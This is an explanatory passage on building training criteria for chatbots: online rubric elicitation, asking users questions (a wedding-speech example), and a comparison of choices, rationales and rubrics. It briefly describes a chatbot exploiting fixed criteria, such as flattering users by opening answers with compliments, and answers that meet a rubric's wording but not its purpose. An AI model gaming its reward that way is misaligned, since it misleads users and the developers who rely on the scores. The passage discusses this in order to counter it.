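Fixing the criteria in advance makes scores comparable throughout training, but the chatbot can learn to exploit criteria that don't change. *Online Rubrics Elicitation from Pairwise Comparisons* (2025) instead adds criteria during training by comparing the current model's answers with those of a reference model. If the chatbot starts opening every answer with a compliment, for example, the comparison could reveal the habit and lead to a criterion against it. The paper reports improvements of up to 8% over fixed criteria.

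### Asking the user

A written criterion may not mean what its author intended. OpenAI acknowledges that it inferred its proposed changes from participants' rankings and explanations without asking them whether they agreed with the wording. Interactive elicitation is meant to avoid this problem. A model asks someone what they want and uses each answer to choose the next question.

Suppose a user wants help writing a speech for her brother's wedding. The model could start with several possible rubrics that differ on whether the speech should be funny, mention their late father, or be short. If each question has two equally likely answers, three questions are enough to distinguish eight rubrics. The model could then write out the rubric for her to correct, and draft two openings to see whether she picks the one that scores higher on it.

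The last step matters because she may say she wants a funny speech and then dislike every joke. Showing her two openings also lets her react to something she couldn't have described beforehand. But the questions can influence her answers, just as CoVal's ready-made criteria may have influenced what its participants wrote. If the model asks only about humour and length, she may not think to mention that her brother hates being the centre of attention.

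### Choices, rationales and rubrics compared

Suppose an annotator compares two emails declining a job offer and picks the shorter one. Her choice doesn't show whether she cares about length. She might say that the longer email "over-explains", which tells us more than her choice does if it's her real reason. A rubric might include the criterion "gives no more than one reason for declining". A developer can apply that criterion to thousands of other emails, but it will be wrong for some that need more than one reason.

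| | What it captures | How it fails |
|---|---|---|
| **Choice** | Which answer someone preferred, including for reasons she can't put into words | Hides the reason and the strength of the preference, and can reward length or style |
| **Rationale** | What someone noticed, or believes mattered, in a particular pair | May not describe the real cause, and may be too vague to use |
| **Rubric** | What an answer should do, in a form that people can dispute and reuse | Can omit what matters, conflict with itself, or reward answers that meet the wording but not the purpose |

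A written rubric, people's choices and the reasons they give can each help to correct the others. If the rubric keeps favouring answers that people reject, their reasons may suggest a missing criterion, which the developer can test on choices that weren't used to write it. If people keep choosing answers that break a rule the developer considers essential, such as not inventing a returns policy, the developer can keep the rule and explain why.
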